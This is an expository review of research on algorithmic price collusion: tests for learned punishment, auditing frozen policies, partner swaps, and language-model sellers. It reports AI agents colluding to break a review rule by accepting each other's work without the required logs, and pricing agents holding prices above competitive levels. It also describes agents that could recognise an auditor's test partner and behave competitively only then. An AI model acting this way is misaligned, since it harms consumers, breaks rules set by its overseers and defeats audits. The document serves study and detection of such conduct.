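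Penalizing draws doesn't solve this problem. If every game ends in a draw, the agents learn no more from a result of −1,000 than from a result of 0. That is why the sumo agents needed help with exploration as well as a penalty. In Pommerman, an agent gets a signal while it is still placing bombs, but the signal mostly trains it to place fewer. Once both agents stop placing them, every game ends in the same way and there is little to learn from.

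Li and colleagues trained four models on three fixed games: tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Over 200 training steps, the share of draws rose from 7–13 percent to 25–31 percent. When the models trained on a much larger collection that included 26 computer-written games, the share ended at 5–15 percent. The researchers had screened these games in advance, requiring, for example, that at least a quarter of matches between two reference programs have a winner.

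They explain the rise in draws in the fixed games as models learning to play to a draw. In tic-tac-toe this would be a success, since neither side can force a win, and the game is small enough to check every position. But the draw rate alone can't confirm the explanation, because agents that had forgotten how to attack would produce the same trend. Some useful learning also continued despite the draws, as one of the models, Qwen3-4B, improved from 60.6 to 62.5 percent on a set of reasoning tests after training on the three fixed games.

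The organizers of the Pommerman competitions planned to replay any drawn match and, if the replay was also a draw, to play again on a board that shrinks until an agent wins. This always produces a winner, but it may be the agent that was best at avoiding the others.

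## Testing whether the punishment is real

When researchers force one pricing program to cut its price, the rival usually cuts too and both prices then climb back, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. But two frozen policies could behave this way even if deviations were profitable. Researchers therefore also compare the response with that of a *null model*, here a pair of agents that have learned nothing, and calculate whether any deviation, however long or complicated, would be profitable.

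Lopes de Moraes and De Losso applied all three tests to their 1,024 pairs of Q-learners. Each pair had trained for two million rounds in the test market before the researchers froze both policies.

### Forcing a cut, then a rise

The researchers let each pair settle, then set one agent's price for a single round to whatever would earn it the most in that round. Afterwards both agents followed their tables again. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.303, from 1.775 to about the Nash price. In 98.2 percent of pairs, both prices later returned to their old pattern.

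Den Boer and colleagues had pointed out that the original 2020 experiment reported mostly averages, which could hide many pairs that behaved differently. These counts remove that doubt, since nearly every pair in the replication reacted the same way. The drop was also larger than ordinary competition would produce. A rival maximizing only current profit would have answered a cut to 1.60 with a price of about 1.53.

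Next, the researchers forced the same agent to raise its price to the monopoly level of 1.925. By the demand formula, this increases the rival's profit in that round from 0.322 to 0.396. In 960 pairs, the rival nevertheless cut its price afterwards, to about 1.51, and both prices then returned to the old pattern, as before.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, reported that price increases set off price wars. They also found that algorithms can settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and then punish deviations from them. They note that this behavior is possible in equilibrium, but it doesn't look much like a human cartel.

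Calvano and colleagues responded to an early version of this finding by arguing that the collusion is still genuine, because even a grim trigger punishes price rises. Their logic is right, since a grim trigger treats any departure from the shared price as a defection. If nobody ever raises a price, punishing price rises doesn't reduce profits.

However, Calvano and colleagues also called it puzzling that agents would learn this by trial and error, and the reply doesn't solve the puzzle. A seller that raises its price alone from 1.775 to 1.925 immediately loses 19 percent of that round's profit, so a price war isn't needed to deter the increase. The comparison with a grim trigger is also loose, because sellers following a grim trigger never return to the high price, and these agents nearly always do. And if agents respond to every disturbance with a price war, a price war after a cut is weaker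 evidence that they learned to punish cuts.

Much of the drop may come from table entries that had hardly changed during training. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best permitted price against a rival that prices at random is about 1.58. The tables in the 2020 experiment started from the profits a seller would earn against such a rival, so an entry that had hardly changed would lead to a price of about 1.58 after any deviation, large or small, up or down. The rivals actually dropped their prices to between 1.47 and 1.54, so they had learned something more, but the starting values would still account for more than 60 percent of the drop.

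This also weakens the best evidence from the 2020 experiment, that small cuts made both prices fall below the cut price. A stale entry would have the same effect, because 1.58 is below a small cut to 1.74. In separate theoretical work, Lambin goes further and argues that prices rise because the agents learn at the same time, and that the apparent punishment is spurious.

### Why the old prices come back

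After a disturbance, two frozen Q-learners with one round of memory always end up in a fixed price or a cycle, whatever their tables contain. They have only 225 possible situations, and each leads to exactly one next situation, so the pair must eventually return to a situation it has already been in and repeat itself from then on. Settling into a stable pattern is therefore not evidence of a learned rule. The only open question is whether the pair returns to the same price or cycle as before the disturbance.

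Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed every pair from all 225 starting points. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every starting point led to the same final pattern. Such a pair will return to its old prices after a cut, a rise or any other change, because it has only one final pattern.

They then repeated the test on 1,024 pairs with random tables:

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Final patterns per pair, on average | 1.13 | 3.39 |
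| Share of starting points leading to the main pattern | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials that returned exactly to the old prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Rounds needed to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

The figures for random pairs match what probability theory predicts. If each of 225 points leads to a randomly chosen point, there are on average about 3.3 final patterns, and two random starting points lead to the same one about two thirds of the time. So prices returning in 70 percent of trials would not be evidence of punishment. But the trained pairs returned more reliably and much faster than the random pairs, and usually to higher prices.

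Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat this as their pivotal test, since a pair that returns after every disturbance isn't selecting which ones to recover from. The test shows that the return is poor evidence of a punishment rule, but it isn't evidence against one. When two players both use win-stay, lose-shift, they get back to cooperation from all four possible situations, yet if they are patient enough, this is an equilibrium enforced by punishment. Knowing that prices always end up in the same pattern doesn't settle whether cheating is deterred, because that depends on what a cheater earns along the way.

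### Whether any deviation would pay

That can be calculated. Once the rival's policy is frozen, let $r(s)$ be the price it charges in situation $s$. The most a seller can earn from that point on is

$$V(s) = \max_p \left[\pi(p, r(s)) + \delta\, V(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the new situation after the seller charges $p$ and the rival charges $r(s)$. With 225 situations, a computer can solve this exactly. The solution takes account of all the rival's reactions, and it covers every possible plan, including ones that go on deviating forever. The best-response gain is the difference between this value and what the seller earns by following its own table.

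A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. On average, the seller gained 0.035 in the round of the cut and lost 0.208 later, after discounting. But the best full plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, and by as much as 93.7 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response.

Both results can hold because the one-round test makes the seller go back to its own table right after the cut. In an invented example, both sellers charge 1.775, and the rival answers a cut to 1.60 with a price of 1.47. If the seller also charges 1.47 in that round, both go back to 1.775. But if it charges 1.55 instead, it reaches a rarely used entry in the rival's table that sets the rival's price at 1.85, and the rival then stays at 1.85 as long as the seller charges 1.60.

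| Round | One-round cut: seller / rival | Profit | Longer plan: seller / rival | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 / 1.775 | 0.353 | 1.60 / 1.775 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 1.47 / 1.47 | 0.222 | 1.55 / 1.47 | 0.216 |
| 3 onward | 1.775 / 1.775 | 0.322 | 1.60 / 1.85 | 0.382 |

Compared with staying at 1.775, the one-round cut lowers the seller's total discounted profit by 0.064, or about 1 percent, while the longer plan raises it by 16 percent.

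So part of the loss from a forced cut comes from the cheating seller's own table. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) describes an extreme version, in which algorithms learn reward-punishment schemes that don't depend on the rival's actions at all, and self-punishment keeps prices high. A forced cut could then lose money even if the rival did nothing, but a seller free to choose its own prices could skip the punishment.

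If its rival never reacted, a seller could collect the average one-round gain of 0.035, about 11 percent of the profit at 1.775, in every round. The best plan against the actual rivals gained more, 17.5 percent. The comparison is rough because profits varied between agents, but it suggests that the rivals' reactions helped a patient cheat more than they hurt it, when real punishment would have done the reverse.

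In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, the average firm had lost only 0.2 percent by not playing a best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two results are compatible because, as they read it, the earlier calculation checked only single price changes, and only in situations that the settled pair reached. By a standard result, if no single change is profitable in any situation, no sequence of changes is either, but applying this result requires checking all 225 situations. In the example above, the crucial improvement comes in round 2, in a situation the pair would reach only if a seller deviated.

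Their reading seems plausible. The 2020 experiment reported an average loss of 1.8 percent across all 225 situations. At a discount factor of 0.95, a plan that gained 1.8 percent in every round would gain 36 percent in total, so a longer plan could gain a lot even when single-step losses are small. If the 2020 figure instead refers to full best responses, the two experiments contradict each other.

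Training might also explain part of the gap. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed time and restarted from a random situation every 10,000 rounds, whereas the 2020 agents trained without interruption until their policies stopped changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five new pairs by the original rule, the average best-response gain fell to 10.4 percent, and the one-round price cut lost money in all five. Five pairs are too few for a precise figure, but 10 percent is still roughly what a seller could gain from a rival that ignored its price cuts.

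### A market with only two prices

Den Boer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by shrinking the market until they could check everything. They allowed only the Nash price ("low") and the monopoly price ("high"), which leaves 16 possible rules per firm and 256 pairs of rules. In one of these pairs, the firms behave as follows:

| Last round | Firm A charges | Firm B charges |
|---|---|---|
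| Both high | High | High |
| Only A low | Low | Low |
| Only B low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

Suppose a researcher forces A to charge the low price once. In the next round both firms charge the low price, and then both return to the high one. A gains 0.030 from the cut and loses 0.115 a round later, so the cut is unprofitable. This pattern counted as punishment in the 2020 experiment.

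Yet B could charge the low price forever and A would never respond. B would earn 0.368 per round instead of 0.3375, or 9 percent more, so the pair isn't in equilibrium. Forcing B to cut its price would have revealed this here, so a researcher should at least test both firms. Den Boer and colleagues also recommend testing permanent cuts and rises, not only one-round cuts.

They then trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners in this market. About 41 percent learned win-stay, lose-shift and 2 percent learned the grim trigger, both of which are enforced equilibria. Another 4 percent always charged the low price. The remaining 53 percent weren't in equilibrium. Across all pairs, both agents charged the high price about three quarters of the time, so a substantial share of the high prices had no effective threat behind them.

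But 41 percent is a lot of real enforcement for such simple learners. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also used a market simple enough to interpret the learned strategies, and the most successful algorithms there used win-stay, lose-shift too. So Q-learners can learn to enforce cooperation when the table is small. A table has eight entries with two prices but 3,375 with fifteen, and as exploration fades, the agents keep updating only the few entries they regularly use.

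Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this explanation by adding more prices without more training. The average collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. Prices stayed above the Nash level even in the 200-price case.

That last result probably has little to do with learned coordination. With 200 prices, a table has eight million entries, and the agents trained for only two million rounds, so they can't have tried most entries even once. An index of 0.23 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is again the best price against a random rival. Nearly all the pairs ended up in the same place, as one would expect if their tables had hardly changed from the starting values.

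### Meeting a rival that really punishes

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each of 2,048 trained agents with a scripted grim trigger, a rival that responds to any defection by competing permanently. An agent that has learned that cheating brings retaliation might be expected to cooperate with such a rival. They had to start both players at the cooperative price, because a grim trigger treats any other starting price as a defection and never cooperates. Within four rounds, 77 percent of the agents undercut the grim trigger and set off permanent competition.

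This shows that the agents hadn't learned a general lesson about punishment, but it is weaker evidence that they couldn't enforce their own arrangement. An agent that settled at 1.775 with its partner may have a table in which every other shared price counts as a departure. If it starts from one of those prices, it will cut its price immediately, even if it would have enforced 1.775 effectively.

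The researchers also compared each agent's reactions with those of a seller that maximizes only its current profit, and found an average rank correlation of just 0.18. This is weak evidence about enforcement, because a grim trigger would also have a low correlation. It charges the Nash price after nearly every move by its rival, so its reactions hardly vary with the size of the rival's price cut.

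Writing punishment rules by hand in the agents' own format was a more useful check. A table with 225 situations could hold both a grim trigger, which used the agent's own last price to mark whether punishment had begun, and a milder rule that punished only while the rival kept undercutting. So if the agents didn't learn such rules, it wasn't because their memory was too small.

### Looking for punishment in a map of the strategies

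Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, represent the learned tables as a *strategy graph*, with a point for every situation and an arrow to the situation that follows it. An auditor could draw one by querying the frozen policies for their prices in each situation, without needing the source code, the training data or an estimate of demand.

To find out what punishment looks like in such a graph, they started with a version of the test market that has three prices, nine situations and 101 Nash equilibria, all of them known. In a simple competitive equilibrium, every situation leads straight to the low price. In a typical collusive one, almost every situation leads first to a punishment round, in which both firms charge the low price, and only from there back to the high price. All 25 fully collusive equilibria also had a single final pattern,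 which confirms that having only one is compatible with enforcement.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners with 15 prices and discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. Across all pairs, the profit version of the collusion index had a correlation of 0.67 with the size of the largest bottleneck and −0.67 with the number of situations leading directly to the final pattern. Among the patient pairs with an index above 0.8, the typical bottleneck lay on the return path from 223 of the 224 situations outside the final pattern.

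A random map would hardly ever have such a strong bottleneck, so these pairs had learned more structure than the random-table comparison might suggest. But the correlations show only that graphs with a punishment-like shape tend to go with high profits, not that the punishment is harsh enough to deter a clever cheat. A pair could send most deviations through a price war and still leave a profitable way around it. Calculating best-response gains for the same pairs would show whether those with strong bottlenecks are harder to exploit.

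The method also misses grim triggers. A grim trigger never returns to the high price after a deviation, so no other part of the graph leads to the high price, and most situations lead to competition. Of the 28 equilibria that the method classified as competitive, 27 were grim triggers. This may not matter much for Q-learners, which almost never learn a grim trigger, but a person could write one in a few lines of code.

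Eschenbaum and Meylahn present their measures as a screen, not as proof of collusion. The measures have no cutoff that works across markets, and a bottleneck could come from an operational constraint or from an arbitrary entry that the agents rarely use. The number of questions an auditor has to ask also grows quickly with the number of firms and the length of their memory. Two firms with 15 possible prices each and one round of memory have 225 situations, but three firms with two rounds of memory have about 11 million.

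### Punishments a test can miss

Forcing a price cut for only one round can also make real enforcement look like a learning failure. Suppose an agent remembers three rounds and starts a price war only after three cuts in a row, which is sensible if rivals sometimes make mistakes. It would not respond to a single forced cut, so the cut would look profitable, even though a seller that kept cutting would end up worse off. A cautious agent in a noisy market might also ignore small cuts and react only to large ones.

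The Q-learners in these experiments remember only one round, so they can't count cuts this way. For agents with longer memories, a researcher would have to force cuts of different sizes and lengths. The exact best-response calculation handles the problem automatically if its list of situations includes everything the agent remembers.

Freezing the policies rules out another kind of retaliation, because a rival that is still learning will eventually respond to its lower profit by trying other prices, as the memoryless sellers did in the experiments on failed learning. Once the rival began to adjust, a seller following the best plan would gain less than 17.5 percent. The seller would also have to find that plan first, and the researchers could find it only because they had the rival's complete table.

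### Deep networks

Companies are more likely to use neural networks than tables, and not all of these tests work on networks. A researcher can still force a price cut or increase, or pair a network with a scripted opponent. The argument that prices must eventually repeat requires a finite number of situations, so it fails for networks that set continuous prices. Researchers usually can't compute an exact best response either. They can train a new agent to look for profitable deviations, as Koulouris and Campajola did for traders selling the same asset, but if it finds none, a better agent still might.

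In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee (2026) tried to make the networks easier to interpret. Two deep Q-networks competed in the test market, with permitted prices about twice as far apart as in the 2020 experiment. Each network received four facts instead of a raw price history: its own price level, its rival's price level, the direction of the rival's recent moves, and how long that movement had lasted. It then chose one of six moves relative to the rival's price, from a large cut to a rise of three price steps.

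Across 100 training runs, prices averaged 1.646, which is an index of 0.38. Banerjee then forced the rival to change its price and hold it there for five rounds. Unlike the Q-learners, these agents responded to cuts and rises in opposite directions:

| Forced change in the rival's price | Agent's response |
|---|---|
| Up 0.157 | Up 0.099 |
| Up 0.236 | Up 0.066 |
| Down 0.157 | Down 0.057 |
| Down 0.236 | Down 0.074 |

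These agents matched 36 percent of the rival's smaller price cut and 31 percent of the larger one. By the demand formula, a competitor maximizing only its current profit would match roughly 40 percent of a rival's cut, so the drops are no bigger than ordinary competition would produce. Banerjee, however, describes the agents as punishing cuts and accommodating rises, as a sensible cartel would.

The design also makes this pattern easy to produce, because the networks choose prices relative to the rival's. An agent that always picked the same move would follow its rival's price up and down without having learned anything about rewards or punishments.

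Banerjee's stronger evidence comes from starting both sellers at a high price and forcing one of them to make a deep cut. That seller lost more in the price war that followed than it had gained from the cut. This is the same kind of evidence as the one-round test on Q-learners, and most of those passed even though another deviation would have been profitable. Since Banerjee's networks choose from a fixed set of prices and use a limited history, it may be possible to calculate a full best response to them too.

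## Changing the partner to see whether cooperation survives

In most of the tests so far, each agent still faced the partner it had trained with. Giving it a new partner can show how much of its cooperation depends on the original one. A strategy such as tit-for-tat should work with any partner that responds sensibly, but a *pair-specific convention* works only between agents that trained together.

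For example, one pair of sellers might return from a price war to 1.775 in two steps, while another pair takes five. If an agent from the fast pair meets one from the slow pair, it will be back at 1.775 while its new partner is still charging 1.55. Its table may give the same response as for another price cut, and prices fall again. Each agent has learned a way back to the high price that works only with a partner that takes matching steps.

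This resembles *overfitting*, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. For an agent that learns alongside a single partner, the partner's behavior is a large part of the data. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measured the effect by training several pairs separately, then pairing every first player with every second player. If the original pairs earn $D$ on average and the mixed pairs earn $O$, the share of reward lost is $(D-O)/D$. In one simple game, the mixed pairs lost 34.2 percent, although all the agents had trained under identical conditions. Two other games showed no loss, presumably because the players didn't need to coordinate. Another training method cut the loss in the first game to 5.5 percent.

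The loss also depends on how unfamiliar the new partner is. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) tested all 900 pairings of 30 agents from three self-play methods. Agents scored higher when the new partner was more similar to their training partner.

### Q-learners meet strangers

In *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, a version of their 2020 paper, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues asked whether firms could train pricing programs offline. They gave their trained Q-learners new partners, switched off exploration, and let the programs keep learning. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose quickly as the new partners adapted to each other. It ended somewhat below its old level, though it recovered fully if the programs also resumed exploring.

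Calvano and colleagues concluded that coordination was almost completely specific to each pair. They thought offline training might still help, because the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs took. But the original pairs couldn't settle until their random exploration had mostly faded, and the experiment was designed so that this took hundreds of thousands of rounds. The re-matched pairs didn't explore at all, so a fairer comparison would be with untrained programs that don't explore either. The recovery was also slow by commercial standards. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, put it at roughly 40,000 rounds, or about four and a half years if prices change every hour.

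If agents keep learning during a test, it is hard to separate what they learned before it from what they learn during it. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum and Zahn therefore tested trained policies in new environments before letting them adapt. Collusion consistently broke down, and prices tended towards the Nash level. Further learning restored collusion, but only in the environment where the agents did that learning. This was true even of agents that had already learned in several other environments.

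In a longer version with a third author, Mellgren, they found an exception. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, collusion survived a change of partner if each agent's only input was its own last price. Eschenbaum and co-authors attribute this to less overfitting, since the agent has less information about its rival to fit. The restriction also makes punishment impossible, because a frozen agent that sees only its own last price will go through the same sequence of prices whatever its rival does. A rival could undercut it forever, so threats could not have been enforcing the collusion that transferred best.

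Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the largest test. They took frozen agents from their 1,024 pairs, matched them at random 2,000 times, and averaged the long-run price over all 225 starting points. The collusion index fell 80 percent, from 0.669 to 0.134, and in 7.4 percent of matchings the price was below the Nash level. An index of 0.134 corresponds to an average price of about 1.53. If both firms charged that price, the profit version of the index would be about 0.22, close to the 0.20 in the earlier experiment.

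The index fell just as far, to 0.138, when the agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Two agents that both answer a round at 1.775 by charging 1.775 again would stay at that price, but that round is only one of 225 starting points. From the others, the agents have to reach the high price first, and the responses in their tables don't combine to get them there. The test therefore shows that agents that weren't trained together can't reach a high price, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could keep one.

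Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's conclusion that the policies carry nothing over to a new partner is probably too strong. Two agents with random tables would charge about 1.70 on average, the middle of the permitted range, which is an index of 0.50. The re-matched agents charged much less, so they must have kept a tendency to price low in unfamiliar situations. They also priced low against nine scripted opponents, with an average index of 0.155. Even against an opponent that always charged the monopoly price, their index was only 0.22.

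Agents would behave like this if they answered every departure with a price war, or if their rarely used entries had hardly changed since the start of training. In the 2020 experiment, a typical trained pair placed in any unfamiliar situation first moved towards low prices and then raised them again. Agents that did not train together seem to lower their prices without raising them again.

### Language-model agents that keep accepting

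Language-model agents can carry a written record of their past into a new partnership. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested how carrying this record affects pairs that had already started breaking a rule together. The task came from earlier work by Shi and co-authors. In each episode, two agents each check a Python function for bugs, send each other two messages of up to 200 characters, and then accept or reject each other's work.

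The rule lets an agent accept only after seeing the complete log of its partner's work. Logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, so they never fit into the messages, and agents are only allowed to reject. But an agent earns 10 points if it correctly judges whether its partner did the task right, and another 10 if its partner correctly judges its work. Accepting therefore usually earns more points than rejecting. Cahyono called an episode collusive if both agents accepted.

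After a pair's second collusive episode, Cahyono saved its history and then continued from that point under different conditions, changing one thing each time. The experiment used 15 saved histories for each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes, usually five per history, in which both agents accepted:

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
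|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, rewards continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stopped, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stopped, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards stopped, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards stopped, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received rewards never colluded, so the rewards started the collusion but weren't needed to keep it going.

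To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory and left its partner's intact. With rewards stopped, the wiped agent rejected its partner's work every time, which ended the pair's collusion. The agent that kept its memory still accepted its partner's work in 73 percent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent with DeepSeek and 56 percent with Gemini. Under the usual interpretation of a partner swap, this agent had learned something of its own.

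After the swap, the remaining agent kept accepting work from a newcomer that always rejected its own, so it had probably not learned to enforce cooperation. While the rewards last, an agent gains by accepting good work whether or not its partner accepts in return, so neither agent needs to threaten the other. The partner still had some influence, because GPT-6-Luna and Gemini accepted less often than they had with their old partners. Cahyono's explanation is that the agents had come to believe a summary was enough evidence.

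Other results support this. When Cahyono lifted the character limit and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, so they weren't just repeating "accept". In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, they also never lied to an auditor about whether they had received a complete log.

When rewards continued, the newcomer often learned to accept as well. Gemini pairs began colluding again within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs when one agent had kept its memory, compared with 4 of 15 when both were fresh. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always resumed colluding, even when both agents were fresh. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was built on a different model.

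Wiping both agents' memories always ended collusion when the rewards had stopped, but wiping only part of their memories usually didn't. Deleting past messages ended it for GPT-6-Luna, cut it to 45 percent for Gemini and had no effect on DeepSeek. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, agents that could remember only their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. The unrewarded collusion they could still remember wasn't enough to sustain it.

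Whether collusion persists may depend on the task. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that rewards had stopped nearly ended collusion, which occurred in 4 percent of episodes (1 of 25) instead of 56 percent.

Cahyono also tried partner replacement in a pilot with pricing markets, using GPT-6-Luna. Three of five markets reached prices in a range around the monopoly level. In those three, when neither firm was replaced, both stayed in the range for all 30 of the following rounds. This fell to 9 of 30 rounds with one newcomer and 1 of 30 with two. Prices left the range by going up, because the newcomers opened near the highest permitted price. The drop therefore isn't good evidence that a convention broke down, and Cahyono didn't count the pilot as a usable test. A partner swap is informative only if one knows what fresh agents would do, and preferably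 they would compete.

### Markets with different models

Sellers in a real market may never have trained together at all. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, paired language-model sellers that differed in various ways, in a market with the same Nash and monopoly prices as the test market. One seller was always a patient agent, running on a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. Each pairing had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds:

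| The other seller | Price | Above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, also patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Smaller model (14 billion parameters), also patient | 1.78 | 21% |
| Same model, told to maximize only immediate profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| Same model, one seller unable to see the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Q-learner that kept learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% |

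Keppo and colleagues conclude that most differences between sellers weaken collusion, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the collusion was specific to the original pair. A seller must be patient and able to see its rival's prices to punish undercutting, so removing either condition should lower prices even if the original pair enforced high prices perfectly.

The frozen Q-learner comes closest to a true change of partner, because it had trained with another Q-learner. The language model tried to hold a steady price, but the Q-learner kept jumping between prices, and the two never settled. When a pair didn't settle, Keppo and colleagues reported the lower of the two final prices, so the last two rows somewhat understate the average price.

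*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) varied only the model, keeping goals and information constant. Four sellers competed in a larger version of the test market, with a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers were the cheapest models from four providers, tested in 11 combinations with 20 runs each. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit index averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's score was negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left.

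The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. The particular mix seemed to matter more. The index reached 0.92 with two Gemini and two Claude sellers, and 0.73 with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, about three times the level of DeepSeek alone. With one seller of each model, it was 0.02. Most of the individual differences from single-model markets weren't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any one mix.

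Gemini sellers tended to keep prices high, but they earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that shared a market with them. In markets shared with DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79. That small gap gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers that were undercut lowered their price in the next round only 22 percent of the time. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm holds a high price and the others sell more by charging slightly less. A seller that lets its rivals undercut it for more than a hundred rounds does little to enforce the high price.

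*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. One agent chose its price from the full price history. The other saw only a summary of its own results and produced a probability for each price. The first agent set a high price, and the second learned to charge just below it. From time to time, the first briefly cut its price to win back customers, then raised it again. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". It can keep both sellers' prices above cost even though neither holds back from undercutting the other.

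### Reading the result of a swap

A failed partner swap doesn't show that the original pair lacked enforcement. Suppose one pair of sellers shares a price of 1.70, another shares 1.80, and all four sellers follow the same kind of rule. A seller charges its pair's shared price if, in the last round, both sellers charged that price or both charged 1.47. Otherwise, it charges 1.47.

Both pairs recover from any disturbance within two rounds, and the threat of punishment deters price cuts. At 1.80, the best one-round cut gains about 0.037, while the round at 1.47 that follows costs about 0.10 after discounting. But if a seller from one pair meets a seller from the other, they never settle on a price, because their pairs enforced different ones. After a round at 1.47, one charges 1.70 and the other 1.80. Each treats this as a deviation, so both go back to 1.47, and the cycle repeats. Their average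 price is about 1.61, an index of 0.30, compared with 0.50 and 0.72 in the original pairs, so both arrangements fail the test even though each was perfectly enforced.

Agents may also fail with unfamiliar partners because their training rewarded it. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) discusses training that rewards agents for doing well with their own partner and badly with others. The agents can learn to recognize an unfamiliar partner and sabotage the game. A pricing program with this ability could collude with its usual rivals and compete normally against an auditor's test program. The paper's remedy is to make each situation an agent sees equally likely with either kind of partner, so the agent can't tell which kind it has.

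Cooperation that survives the swap is ambiguous too, because the new partner may have the same habits as the old one. In Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50, whichever sellers they faced. Two Gemini sellers with no shared history would therefore open at the same price out of habit. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) similarly argues that bidding agents from different firms can act in a coordinated way in auctions without communicating, because they run on the same underlying model. A partner from another provider is a better test, although models trained on similar text may still share habits.

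It therefore helps to combine the swap with a test of whether undercutting pays in the original pair:

| | Undercutting pays | Undercutting loses money |
|---|---|---|
| High prices survive a new partner | A shared habit, such as always charging the same price | Enforcement that the agent brings with it, or no conflict of interest |
| High prices collapse with a new partner | A learning failure specific to the pair | Enforcement that depends on the pair's own convention |

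Most of the 1,024 pairs belong in the lower left, because their prices collapsed and in nearly all of them at least one agent could have gained by deviating. Sellers that see only their own last price belong in the upper left.

A more direct way to test whether an agent can enforce cooperation by itself is to replace its partner with an opponent that maximizes its own payoff against that agent. Luo and colleagues did this by freezing trained policies and calculating the best response to each. If the best response is to cooperate, and both sides earn a lot, the agent can enforce cooperation without a partner that shares its conventions. Tit-for-tat passes this test if players are patient, but a player that always cooperates fails because its opponent does best by defecting.

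Some of their Q-learning policies passed, which suggests that trial and error can produce enforcement that isn't tied to one partner. Policies from UCB, the bandit algorithm described earlier, had also colluded with their training partners but were often exploitable. Yet Q-learners from separate training runs could earn less than under ordinary competition when Luo and colleagues paired them and let neither adapt. A policy can therefore make cooperation the best choice for a rival that knows it thoroughly and still end up in a price war with a policy it didn't train with.

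## What language-model agents learn and do in markets

A Q-learner has to cut its price to learn that price cuts bring retaliation. A language model's training text already discusses price wars at length, so an agent built on one might avoid price cuts, or retaliate against them, from the first round. It can also explain its prices, but the explanation may have little to do with how it would respond to a rival that undercut it.

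### How two prompts changed the price

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in the test market for 300 rounds. Each round, a seller's prompt contained its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. GPT-4 keeps no memory between calls, so it also wrote plans and insights that were included in the next round's prompt. The prompt didn't give the demand formula, mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the rival was a program.

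The researchers picked GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the monopoly price when it had no competitors.

Two versions of the prompt began with the instruction that long-run profit was the top priority, and both encouraged the seller to explore. One version, P1, then added a warning against actions that would hurt profitability, while the other, P2, added a note that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs of each, prices generally ended up above the Nash level. P2 sellers' prices averaged about 1.69, an index of 0.48. P1 sellers charged clearly more, sometimes more than a monopolist would.

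P2 gave its sellers no information that the P1 sellers lacked. When asked under P1 whether undercutting typically sells more, GPT-4 answered yes all 20 times. A similar change of wording affected profits in auctions between two bidders who valued the item equally. Bidders reminded that low bids cost less averaged a profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value, while those reminded that high bids win more often averaged 0.6 percent.

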